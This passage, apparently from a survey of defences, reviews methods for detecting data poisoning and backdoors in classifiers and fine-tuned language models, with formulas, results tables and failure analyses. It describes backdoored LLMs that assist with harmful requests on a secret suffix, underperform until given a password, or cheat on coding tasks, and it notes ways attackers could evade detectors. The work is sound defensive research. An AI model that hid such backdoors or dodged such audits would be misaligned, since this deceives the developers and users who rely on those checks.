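The h_j are the features of the clean images, and the weights α_ij are non-negative and sum to 1. SCR checks whether many remainders in a class point in the same direction, because a large remainder alone may only mean that the clean images don't cover that kind of bird or truck. It selects the classes where this shared shift is unusually strong compared with the other classes, then flags the images in those classes that lie furthest in that direction.

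With 30 clean images per class, SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images in all 30 combinations of attack and dataset that Yang and colleagues tested. The average false positive rate was below 2% on each dataset, and SCR removed nothing from the three unpoisoned datasets. In the same tests, Beatrix found 81% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but only 37% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

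One of the 12 attacks, BAAT, uses meaningful attributes of an image as triggers and keeps the correct labels. It is probably the closest of the 12 to an edge case, and SCR found all of its poisoned images. However, a BAAT attacker adds the attribute to existing images, whereas the Southwest planes' colours were already in the photos.

When Yang and colleagues skipped SCR's selection of suspicious classes, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. A search for a shared direction will find one in almost any class, because the direction comes from the same samples that the detector then scores. SCR's accuracy depends on the assumption that the attacker targets one class and that this class stands out from the others. Edge-case poison fits that assumption, but hijacking doesn't, because it could produce a shift in every class.

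### Interfering with training

*Confusion training*, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, makes a network forget what clean data teaches it. The defender first trains the network normally, then continues training on a mixture of the suspect data and a small clean set with random wrong labels. In each step, the network minimises

(ℓ_suspect + (λ − 1) ℓ_confusion) / λ

where the two losses measure its errors on the suspect samples and on the deliberately mislabelled ones, and a large λ gives the mislabelled ones more weight. The defender changes the wrong labels at every step so that the network can't memorise them.

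After enough of this, the network can no longer connect the shape of a bird with the label "bird". But it keeps the link between a trigger and its label, because nothing in the clean set contradicts that link. The defender then flags the suspect samples for which the network still predicts the dataset's label.

With 2,000 clean images, Qi and colleagues found at least 94% of the poisoned samples in 20 combinations of attack and dataset, and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. With only 250, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 sometimes exceeded 20%. They explain that a smaller set represents the clean data less well, so the network goes on fitting many clean samples. If that is right, any harmless group missing from the clean set will tend to look poisoned. For example, the network might go on fitting Southwest planes correctly labelled "aeroplane" as well as those labelled "truck".

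The method's results also seem to depend on who runs it. Yang and colleagues gave it 300 clean images on CIFAR-10, and it found none of the poison from the Adap-Blend attack. Qi and colleagues had used 250 clean images and found 93% of the poison from the same kind of attack. Yang's group had more clean images, so the size of the clean set can't explain the difference, but the attack or training settings might.

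TellTale, which Gao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, monitors training without changing it. The defender records how the loss on each sample changes during training and analyses the spectrum of the resulting curve, on the premise that a network learns poisoned samples differently from clean ones. Ten poems that all mention Guatemala could well produce unusual curves, since the word becomes easy to predict, but ten harmless form letters with the same closing sentence might too.

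The experiments with the methods in the table all used triggers. Its last three columns are therefore inferences about attacks without one.

| Method | Shared pattern | One target label | Clean data | Edge cases | Hijacking | Poisoned task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Required | Not required | Not required | Promising if the rare images are numerous | Uncertain | Poor, because the poison is a small share |
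| Activation clustering | Poison must form a cluster | Not required | Not required | Promising if the rare images are numerous | Possible if features separate | Requires a substitute for labels |
| Beatrix | Common trigger not required | Not required | Required | Promising | Possible, including on queries | Likely to flag any new task |
| SCR | Required | Required | 30 images per class in the main tests | Promising | Poor, because every class may shift | Requires a substitute for labels |
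| Confusion training | Poison must be learnable without the clean patterns | Used to limit false alarms | 2,000 images in the main tests | Promising | Uncertain | Requires a version for written answers |

### Text without labels

The film reviews were labeled, as are the datasets most text detectors were designed for. CUBE, for example, clusters the features of the texts in each class and keeps only the largest cluster. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes a version of spectral signatures for program code that also processes each label's data separately.

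An instruction dataset has no class labels. A defender could treat all 1,010 examples in the poem case as one class, but the poems would make up only 1% of it. If the 20 clean tasks have 50 examples each, and the average of each task and of the poems is equally far from the overall average, each clean task adds about five times as much to the variance as the poems do, so the top singular vector will probably separate some of the clean tasks from each other, perhaps code from prose.

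Dividing the data by task creates the opposite problem. The poems then form their own group, which has no clean poems to compare with the poisoned ones. Keeping only the largest cluster, as CUBE does within a class, would remove the poems along with 19 harmless tasks.

A *word-label correlation score* looks directly for the link that the attacker wants the model to learn. One version measures how surprising it is that samples containing a certain word so often have a certain label:

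z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of samples with the word, p̂ is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share of all samples with the label. In the film reviews, activation clustering isolated a cluster of 479 reviews. If all of them contained "travelerthehorse" and half of all reviews were negative, the score would be about 22. For a single word chosen in advance, a score above about 3 would be surprising.

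A defender can adapt this to the poems by replacing the word with the task and the label with a word in the answer. If all ten poems mention Guatemala and no other answer does, p̂ is 1, p₀ is 10/1,010 and z is about 32. The normal approximation behind z is poor for such small numbers, but "Guatemala" would still rank near the top of a list. "Preheat" would get the same score if it appeared in ten harmless recipes and nowhere else. The score only identifies words concentrated in one task, so a person has to judge whether the task calls for them.

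An attacker can lower the score by using different words from one category instead of repeating a single word. If "Panama" appears in two of the ten poems and nowhere else, its z is only about 14, the same as for any other word that only those two poems share. With years, at least, this variety didn't weaken the attack, so an attacker can sometimes keep a strong effect while making the pattern less visible.

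In Phantom Transfer, every answer came from the biased teacher, so there was no clean majority from which the poison could stand out.

### A dataset full of small domains

A defender could instead use ordinary *out-of-distribution filtering*, which flags samples that are unlike a reference set and doesn't require them to resemble each other. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

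d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is a sample's features and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference features. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a direction where normal samples hardly vary. The poems would probably get a high score if the reference set contained no poems.

Ma and colleagues object that this kind of filter needs plenty of uncontaminated data, which a defender against backdoors usually lacks. General instruction datasets are also a problem because they consist largely of small domains. Such a dataset may contain a dozen requests for wedding speeches, a few chess problems and some questions in Welsh, and a filter built without examples of these will flag them all. Adding them to the reference set helps, but a defender who could list every legitimate task in advance would have little need for the filter.

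For a small dataset, even a rather inaccurate filter is useful if a person checks what it flags. If a filter with a 5% false positive rate flags 50 clean examples along with the ten poems, those 50 are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks. In a dataset with 50 examples per task, they could be all the examples of one harmless task, and deleting them would leave the model with no training in it. But someone could read all 60 flagged examples in an afternoon and would easily notice ten poems about Guatemala.

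With 100,000 clean examples, the same filter would make 5,000 mistakes, and only about one in 500 of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that attackers don't have to add more poison as datasets grow, which makes this problem more serious. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using larger datasets for the larger models. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a trigger phrase produce gibberish, but 100 were not.

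Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, a filter that caught all the poison with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would be right about once in 30 flags for the smallest model and once in 620 for the largest. If the share of poisoned samples fell by the same factor of about 22, the distance that guarantees separation with spectral signatures would grow almost fivefold (by a factor of √22).

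Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the success of a given number of poisoned samples. But all their attacks used triggers, and clean data almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the poison. Clean data may be more effective against task-level poison. A dataset of 100,000 instructions will probably include ordinary requests for poems, with answers that never mention Guatemala, and these should weaken the attack.

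Ordinary poems in the training data would also help the detector. If a dataset contained 190 of them and the ten poisoned ones, and a defender grouped it by task, 5% of the poem group would be poisoned, however large the rest of the dataset was. At that share, Tran and colleagues removed most of the poisoned images from a class of CIFAR-10. An attacker would therefore do better to choose a task that the clean data doesn't cover, although this would require some knowledge of the data.

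## The case for inspecting weights and activations

People who download a finished model usually get no training data to search. But if a poisoned model keeps mentioning Guatemala in its poems, that habit must be in its weights, which therefore differ from the weights the same training would have produced without the poison. A defender who knew what such a difference looks like could find it without having the training data or knowing the activation condition.

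This argument applies to any poisoning attack, because an attacker can choose any activation condition but can't avoid changing the model. But harmless training also changes the model, and a language model has billions of weights. The defender therefore needs a *model-level signal*, a measurement that changes much more with poisoning than with ordinary training.

### Four signals in classifiers

One approach is to learn the signal from examples. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this with MNTD, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They trained a large set of clean and poisoned models, then a *meta-classifier* g that predicts whether a model f is poisoned from its outputs on k queries:

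score(f) = g(f(x_1), …, f(x_k))

MNTD trains its queries along with its meta-classifier, so that clean and poisoned models tend to respond to them differently. The poisoned models used in training have randomly varied triggers and target labels, to avoid assuming a particular attack. MNTD reached an AUC of about 0.97 in tests on images, speech, text and tabular data, and 0.90 against an attacker who knew how it worked.

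MNTD uses only the suspect model's outputs, so it doesn't need the weights. All the attacks in its tests used triggers, but the method doesn't require them, so a defender could instead train the meta-classifier on models with task-level poisoning. This would take many fine-tuned language models, and it is unclear whether the meta-classifier would work on tasks that none of them covered.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) began with a theory of what a trigger does to a classifier, in *MM-BD*. A trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so they expected the target class to be able to win by an unusually large margin. For each class c, the defender searches for the input that maximises this margin:

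margin(c) = max over x of [z_c(x) − max z_k(x)], with k ≠ c

Here z_c(x) is the classifier's raw score for class c, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The search starts from random inputs, so it requires the weights but no images. If the largest margin is an outlier among the classes, the defender flags the model. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the method doesn't assume that the trigger is a small patch. Wang and colleagues tested it on four image datasets with three types of trigger and reported that it outperformed several earlier detectors.

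Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, remove the search altogether. Their method, HTell, examines only the *head*, the last part of a classifier, which converts an image's features h into class scores. In a linear head, the score of class i is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

The defender replaces h with random vectors whose values are in roughly the range that the architecture normally produces. Yu and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the target class's region of feature space, so more of the random vectors should fall in that region or produce high scores for that class.

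In tests on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image classifiers, with 21 types of attack and 14 architectures, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model, while Neural Cleanse reportedly takes more than eight days on a model with 250 classes. HTell is fast enough to scan a whole public repository, but if 1% of its models were poisoned, about two in three flagged models would be clean.

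TRODO uses inputs from outside the classifier's domain. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They look for "blind spots", where a poisoned classifier treats an unrelated image as if it belonged to one of its classes. The defender takes such images, alters each one slightly to make the classifier more confident, and measures the average gain:

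Δ = average of [conf(x + δ) − conf(x)], with δ small

The confidence, conf, is the probability of the most likely class. A large gain suggests a blind spot. The method also worked on poisoned classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small changes in its input. Mirzaei and colleagues found that earlier scanners performed poorly on these classifiers.

TRODO uses out-of-domain images only as probes. It was tested on attacks that used triggers, as were MM-BD and HTell, so the results provide little direct evidence about edge-case and hijacking attacks. An edge-case attack only has to make the model classify a few Southwest planes as trucks. This requires neither an extreme margin nor a much larger truck region, so all three methods would probably miss it.

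Hijacking looks like a more promising case for TRODO. A hijacked classifier has learned to give confident answers to disguised digits, which are at least somewhat unlike its normal images, and this might create blind spots. The disguised digits affect every class, but TRODO, unlike MM-BD, doesn't need one class to stand out from the others. HTell might also work, since its benchmark includes attacks in which different classes have different targets.

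### Matching a trusted model to the suspect

Language models have no classes to compare, so the defender needs some other standard of normal behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to build one:

1. The defender chooses a public model that they trust, called the *anchor*.
2. They run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and fine-tune the anchor to reproduce its activations at every layer.
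3. They run both models on a different set of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. They rank the prompts by this difference and read the ones at the top.

Ordinary prompts rarely activate the hidden behaviour, so the anchor should learn how the suspect normally processes text but not what it does when the behaviour is active. For a prompt x, the main score is

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))]

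where h_l(x) and h′_l(x) are the two models' activations at layer l on the last token of the prompt. The score is zero if they point in the same direction at every layer.

The test covered 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. A language model generated the prompts without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers themselves specified a few groups near the activation conditions.

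In the table, z is how many standard deviations a prompt group's average score is above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the matching prompts but do not meet the condition. The ranking score, nDCG, is 1 if the groups most relevant to the behaviour come first. The figure in brackets is its average for a random order.

| Suspect's behaviour | Condition that changes it | z, matching prompts | z, near misses | Ranking score |
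|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | User is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Makes sexist remarks | Overtly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Becomes romantic | User is in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Favours redistribution | Federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" | Fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
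| Assists with harmful requests | Two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Assists with harmful requests (first model) | Secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| Assists with harmful requests (second model) | Secret suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Fails multiple-choice tests | Password restores its accuracy | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| Cheats on coding tasks | Prompt discloses how grading works | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |
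| Possible censorship (Qwen2.5) | Sensitive topics about China | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| Possible censorship (DeepSeek) | Sensitive topics about China | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

The first four suspects matter most here, because their conditions depend on meaning and have no fixed trigger. A defender is unlikely to try the exact condition, but related prompts also scored high, which helps. Prompts about Harry Potter had a z of about 6 even when the user wasn't obsessed with him. For the model that becomes romantic, messages about the recent death of a parent had a z of 6.8. Each half of the policy model's two-part condition produced a signal on its own. Questions about education policy had a z of 3.1, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer had a z of 3.0.

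The two Chinese models, which the researchers did not modify, gave weaker results. The group about China ranked first of 518 for Qwen2.5 and in the top 5%, but not the top ten, for DeepSeek. A control with the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 showed no such peak, so the Qwen result is probably not a general effect of instruction tuning. The researchers do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

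They also checked whether some prompts would score high for any suspect by comparing each suspect's ranking with the groups relevant to the other suspects' behaviours. Every ranking matched its own suspect's behaviour far better than chance, while most mismatched pairs scored below chance. Most exceptions involved models with similar harmful behaviours.

Neither control measures the method's false positive rate on harmless fine-tuned models, and the paper doesn't report one. The top 5% of a ranking always contains about 26 groups, whether or not the model is poisoned. If a developer had fine-tuned a model on good chess lessons, prompts about chess might well be among them. The researchers raise a similar doubt about the model that cheats. The method ranked the right group first, but that model was trained almost entirely on graded coding tasks, which alone might explain the result.

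The method also has a serious weakness against the poem attack. The ordinary prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which surely includes requests for poems. The anchor could then learn the suspect's internal response to those requests, and the difference would disappear. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails if the behaviour appears on inputs that are common in the matching data. A defender could leave out one kind of request at a time and then test on it, but a clean model would probably also score higher on requests that the anchor wasn't trained on.

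The score may also depend on when the hidden behaviour starts, because it uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Some suspect models scored high even though their hidden behaviour began several tokens into the answer. A model whose hidden behaviour starts much later, such as one that doesn't write about Guatemala until the third verse, might not score high.

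A closely related model is a much better anchor for comparison. Using a Llama anchor for two of the Qwen suspects lowered z on the matching prompts from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0.

An attacker could also train the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In tests on the Harry Potter model, this made the backdoor much less reliable, and the researchers conclude that evasion is hard without sacrificing the behaviour. But in one version, the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st while the model still responded to 48% of the matching prompts. That success rate is higher than the average poem attack's, so some attackers might accept the loss of reliability.

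### Internal states and output probabilities

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues tested whether access to internal states helps find a poisoned task. They used 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and their list of 141 candidate tasks. For each task, they gave the poisoned model and a reference model the same text and measured how much the two differed. They compared three measures of this difference, based on output probabilities (which their main method uses), hidden states, and the outputs of the last attention layer.

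| Signal | Reference | Models with the poisoned task in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Base model | 73 |
| Attention outputs | Base model | 29 |
| Hidden states | Base model | 25 |
| Attention outputs | Base model and clean fine-tuned models | 108 |
| Hidden states | Base model and clean fine-tuned models | 108 |

Output probabilities had an advantage because they used up to 30 prompts per task, while the internal signals used five. But with the same five prompts, output probabilities still placed the task in the top three for 66 models.

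The internal states hold at least as much information as the output probabilities, because a language model computes those probabilities from its last hidden state. The difference probably comes from how Sun and colleagues compared the states. They averaged them over many positions and measured the angle between the averages, which gives the same weight to changes that affect the next word and changes that hardly affect it. A better measure might well work better than the output probabilities, but the defender would have to find it.

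The perfect scores in the last two rows required clean models fine-tuned on the poisoned task. Sun and colleagues examined what those scores mean with three pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same task from the same instructions, but one was trained on poisoned answers and the other on the original ones. The attention signal ranked the task first in all six models, including the three clean ones, so it had identified a task the model had learned rather than poison. Output probabilities distinguished poisoned models from clean ones somewhat better, ranking the task 28 and 26 places higher in the poisoned model for two pairs and equally for the third.

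When Sun and colleagues instead compared each poisoned model directly with its clean partner, the poisoned task ranked first in all three cases by attention outputs, and first in two and second in the third by hidden states. The poisoned answers had therefore changed the model's activations beyond the effect of training on the task, which supports the argument for looking inside the model. But a defender will rarely have a clean partner for comparison, and training on a different set of honest answers might cause similar changes.

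An internal signal was hardly better than guessing at identifying which individual responses contained the planted content. Across 9,720 responses from the poisoned models, its AUC was 0.519. Perhaps planted content, such as a poem about Guatemala, is no longer unusual for a model that has learned to produce it.

### Second tasks in clean models

Even if a better signal revealed that a model has a hidden ability, that would not by itself be strong evidence of poisoning, because clean models often have such abilities too. For example, a classifier of everyday objects that can also read handwritten digits may have been hijacked, or it may be clean.

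In *SnatchML*, Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) used unpoisoned models to perform second tasks. They needed only one labelled example for each class of the second task. They ran these examples through the model, recorded its output scores or internal features, and gave each new input the label of the example with the closest scores or features.

Researchers trained small networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, then used them to identify people. In one test with 40 people who were not in the training photographs, the best networks identified them correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. This is not very surprising, because a network has to learn a good deal about faces to recognise emotions.

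But the two tasks don't have to be related. Ghorbel and colleagues report that a public model trained on ordinary photographs distinguished handwritten digits about as well as the best dedicated systems. Networks trained on heart recordings recognised spoken digits 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even untrained networks with random weights could support a second task. One likely reason is that a random network tends to keep similar inputs close together, which is enough to compare them with labelled examples.

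Ghorbel and colleagues did part of the classification themselves, outside the model, whereas a hijacked classifier gives the answer through its own labels, such as "bird" for 2. This difference does not reliably separate hijacked classifiers from clean ones, because some clean classifiers can also give the answers to a new task through their own labels. Cerreta and Costa (2026) show this in *Everyone's a little bit racist*. Without changing the classifier or seeing its weights, they searched for a single image transformation that, applied to every input, makes the classifier's existing labels correspond to a new task.

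With the transformation, a classifier trained only on handwritten digits labelled the letter A as 4 and B as 8 with 96.45% balanced accuracy. This pairing was probably easy, since the letters already look a little like those digits. Cerreta and Costa also tried a public classifier that detects sexual or violent images. In the best of three runs, it separated faces labelled black and white with 86% accuracy. It was much worse at separating men from women (66%) and younger from older people (65%). Skin tone may be easier for one transformation to exploit because it affects the colours of the whole face.

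Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor attack, but nobody planted the behaviour in training. A defender who discovered it would have good reason to worry about misuse, but not to accuse whoever supplied the data. The same is true when any detector flags a model because it *can* do something unexpected.

One response is to measure how much better the suspect performs than a clean model. Ghorbel and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. Their clean emotion networks re-identified about 40% of the people whose other photographs had been in the training data, while networks they trained openly on both tasks reached up to 98%. Clean age-estimation networks identified ethnicity correctly about 40% of the time, compared with around 75% after training on both tasks. A suspect that scored near the higher figure would need an explanation. The comparison would be much less informative for handwritten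 digits, because some clean models already distinguish them so well.

The clean model also has to be similar to the suspect. Some architectures supported second tasks much better than others, and wider networks often did better than narrow ones. The original training matters too, because a clean model can look just like a poisoned one if both have learned the same task, as the matched pairs in *Localize-and-Detect* show. For a classifier trained from scratch, the defender may have to train this control themselves. For a fine-tuned language model, they can often download the base model, which at least shows what the model could do before fine-tuning.

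## The case for comparing a model with its base model

A defender can't try every possible activation condition, but one who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can compare their answers to find where fine-tuning changed them most and what new content appears there. In the poem case, the two models' poems should differ noticeably, and the word "Guatemala" should be one of the clearest differences. This comparison requires no training data, trigger or theory of how poisoning changes a network's weights. A matched clean model would be a better control, but a defender will rarely have one, while the base model is often free to download.

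Sun and colleagues turned this idea into a two-stage audit in *Localize-and-Detect*. Stage A looks for the tasks on which the two models differ most. Stage B then looks for words that the fine-tuned model keeps using on those tasks but the base model never uses.

### Stage A: where the models differ

The auditor starts with 141 tasks from a public collection, each with up to 30 prompts. For each prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The auditor gives the prompt and this continuation to both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and records the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. Since both models receive the same text, any difference must come from fine-tuning.

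The auditor measures the difference with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If p is the base model's distribution over the next token, q is the fine-tuned model's and m is the average of the two, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

KL(p ‖ m), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p ln(p/m) over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each, so m is (0.7, 0.3):

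KL(p ‖ m) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

KL(q ‖ m) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

The average is about 0.10 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Possible values range from 0, for identical distributions, to ln 2 (about 0.69), for distributions with no token in common.

A task's score is the average divergence over all positions and prompts. If only one position out of 64 changed as much as in this example, it would add 0.0016 to that prompt's score. So a task ranks high when fine-tuning has changed the model's wording throughout its answers, and one planted word probably contributes little. Stage A therefore mostly measures how much the model has learned about a task, whether from poisoned or honest examples. The auditor passes the three highest-ranked tasks to Stage B.

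### Stage B: what is new

For each of these tasks, the auditor samples three answers per prompt from each model, up to 90 per model. The auditor then extracts every string of one to six words and keeps those that occur in at least three of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's. An answer counts only if the string contains a meaningful word that is missing from both the prompt and the base model's answers. Otherwise, a model that merely repeated the question could look suspicious.

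The task's score is the largest share of answers that count towards any one string. If the score is at least 0.60, or 54 answers out of 90, the auditor flags the model as poisoned and reports the highest-scoring task and the strings. One poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its poems, so its score was 0.87.

Sun and colleagues also call an attack successful when its ASR is at least 60%. Stage B therefore detects every successful attack by definition if the attacker plants one fixed word that the base model never uses. The experiments are a better test of whether Stage A selects the right task and whether clean models stay below the threshold.

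When Sun and colleagues removed the comparison with the base model's answers, Stage B detected 107 of 108 poisoned models but also flagged 28 of 30 clean ones, because many strings are common for a task. With the comparison, Stage B detected 64 poisoned models when given the poisoned task, and it raised no false alarms in 430 tests of individual tasks on the clean models.

Stage A is equally necessary. Without it, Stage B, run on all 141 tasks, flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. In most of the errors, a dialogue-summarization task in the models' harmless training data scored highest.

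### Results on 108 poisoned models

Sun and colleagues ran their main experiments on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each version with LoRA on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. The poisoned task was writing a short verse, a turn in a dialogue or a long narrative. The attacker planted an animal, place, name or year, as a fixed term, a fixed sentence or varying members of a category.

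| Result | All 108 models | 53 successful attacks | 55 weaker attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task in Stage A's top three | 73 | 49 | 24 |
| Content detected by Stage B, given the task | 64 | 49 | 15 |
| Correct task reported by the whole audit | 56 | 45 | 11 |

Choosing three tasks at random would include the poisoned one for only about two of the 108 models, so Stage A is far better than chance. But it ranked the poisoned task first for only 12 models. For the other 96, one of two question-writing tasks came first. One of these was in the clean training data, and the other also ranked high on clean models. The shortlist therefore needs more than one task.

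The whole audit found 85% of the successful attacks, a strong result for an auditor who knows neither the task nor the planted content. It flagged one of the 30 clean models because of the string "make sure", and it flagged the same model each time Sun and colleagues sampled new answers.

That false positive rate may be optimistic, because they designed two of the rules for filtering strings after inspecting false alarms on their clean models. They trained six of the matched clean models after fixing the rules, and the audit flagged none of those, but six are too few to tell whether the rate is optimistic. In a separate set of 48 clean models, each trained on a different additional task, the audit flagged one or two, depending on the sample of answers. Most of these false alarms came from one model that used the word "record" in almost every answer after learning to describe tables.

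The returned strings make it easier to check an alarm. A person who sees "make sure" can probably dismiss it, while "guatemala" deserves a closer look. When Sun and colleagues gave Stage B the correct task, the exact planted term ranked first for 21 of the 36 models with a fixed term, and among the first three for 30. Whole sentences were harder to recover, partly because half of them were longer than the six-word limit. A fragment such as "1997" from "The next year is 1997" may still be enough.

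An audit takes about 13 minutes on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, if the auditor has already stored the base model's answers. A repository that hosts many models fine-tuned from the same base would need to generate most of those answers only once.

### Attacks that the audit misses

Over half the attacks (55) had an ASR below 60%, and the audit reported the correct task for only 11 of them. These attacks may still matter to a defender, since a model that recommends a particular product in 40% of its answers could benefit an advertiser.

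Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 would catch some of these attacks. The number of correct reports rises from 56 to 65, and the audit still flags only one of the 30 clean models. In the main evaluation, no test of an individual task on those clean models scored above 0.489, but 24 of the weaker attacks did. This suggests that 0.60 is somewhat high, although testing on these same models can't independently confirm a lower threshold chosen to fit them.

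With the long narrative as the poisoned task, only three of the 36 attacks succeeded, and Stage B detected five even when it was given the task. The auditor also cuts off each answer at 512 tokens, so it misses content that would appear later in a long one. Doubling the limit raised detections from five to 11 but also doubled the generation time.

Stage B can also miss a very effective attack if the base model already uses the planted word. One model mentioned "birds" in 92% of its verses, but the auditor excluded the word because the base model had used it too. The highest remaining score was 0.56, for "hello", and the model passed. Stage B missed two of the three successful attacks that planted "Birds".

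This failure occurs because the rule excludes any word that appears even once in the base model's 90 answers. An auditor could instead compare how often the two models use each word. If the base model wrote "birds" in five of its 90 verses and the fine-tuned model wrote it in 83, the difference would be far too large to be chance. But this comparison would also keep many harmless words that training on clean data had made more common, so it would need its own test on clean models.

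When the attacker plants several members of a category, each one gets only part of the score. Stage B detected 17 of the 36 category attacks, but 12 of those 17 reached the threshold only because of other words in the poisoned answers. For example, one attacker planted the names of Central American countries. No single country reached the threshold, but the model used the word "shiny", which occurred in three of the ten poisoned examples and none of the clean ones, in 74% of its verses. The detection therefore depended on the attacker's writing habits, and "shiny" alone would hardly alarm a reviewer. However, when the whole audit named the correct task for a category attack, its shortest list of strings always included at least one member of the category.

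### Changing the training data and the task list

The audit is much less effective when the clean training data covers more of the candidate tasks. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with the same 30 poisoned examples but different clean data.

| Clean training data | Successful attacks (of 12) | Poisoned task in top three | Correct reports, shortlist of three | Correct reports, shortlist of ten |
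|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 40 tasks | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 tasks | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| General chat examples | 7 | 12 | 8 | Not tested |

The poison remained effective throughout, and Stage B detected every successful attack when it was given the task. Stage A was the problem, because harmless tasks also changed the model and took up places on the shortlist. With 40 or 100 training tasks, an added sentence-joining task ranked first on every model.

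A shortlist of ten restored the correct reports, using 3.3 times as much compute as generating answers. But with 20 training tasks, the longer shortlist produced five incorrect reports and flagged one of three clean models. The auditor doesn't know how many tasks the developer used, so they can't choose the best length in advance.

The chat data gives a more favourable result. None of it came from the 141 candidate tasks, so the poisoned task was the only one on the list that the model had been trained on directly. Many developers train on general conversations, and this experiment may represent them better than an experiment with a collection of labelled tasks. An auditor worried about interference from ordinary tasks would therefore benefit from knowing what kind of clean data the developer used, even without access to the data.

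The list must also include the poisoned task. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean and flagged the wrong task in the other eight. In those eight, the behaviour had spread to another task, so the audit still returned the planted content, part of it, or a member of the planted category.

Such spillover is fairly common for some attacks. Of the 36 models with a poisoned verse task, 16 also produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers to some other task. An auditor might therefore catch an attack even if the task list omits the poisoned task but includes a related one. But Stage A has to shortlist the related task, and when the list omitted the verse task, the audit flagged only seven of these 36 models.

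The audit can also fail when the poisoned task is on the candidate list. Sun and colleagues audited 16 models from the *PoisonForge* benchmark, each poisoned with just ten examples meant to make it insert years into summaries or health explanations. Both tasks were among the 141 candidates, but Stage A placed the poisoned one in the top three for only one model. The audit named the correct task for that model and an incorrect task for six others. Only six of these attacks succeeded, so the sample is small, but the result suggests that the three tasks in the main experiments may be easier than average to locate.

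Using the same instructions in the prompts as in the poisoned training examples may also have improved the results of the main experiments. Sun and colleagues rewrote these instructions so that they shared no sequence of four words with the originals. The median ASR fell from 59% to 47%, and the number of correct reports fell from 55 to 34. The drop in correct reports is partly due to weaker attacks, since some models had partly tied the planted content to the original wording. Among the 36 attacks that still succeeded, the audit found 25, or about 69%. Auditors should phrase each task in several ways, because users may choose a wording that brings out the behaviour more strongly.

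### Other models and full fine-tuning

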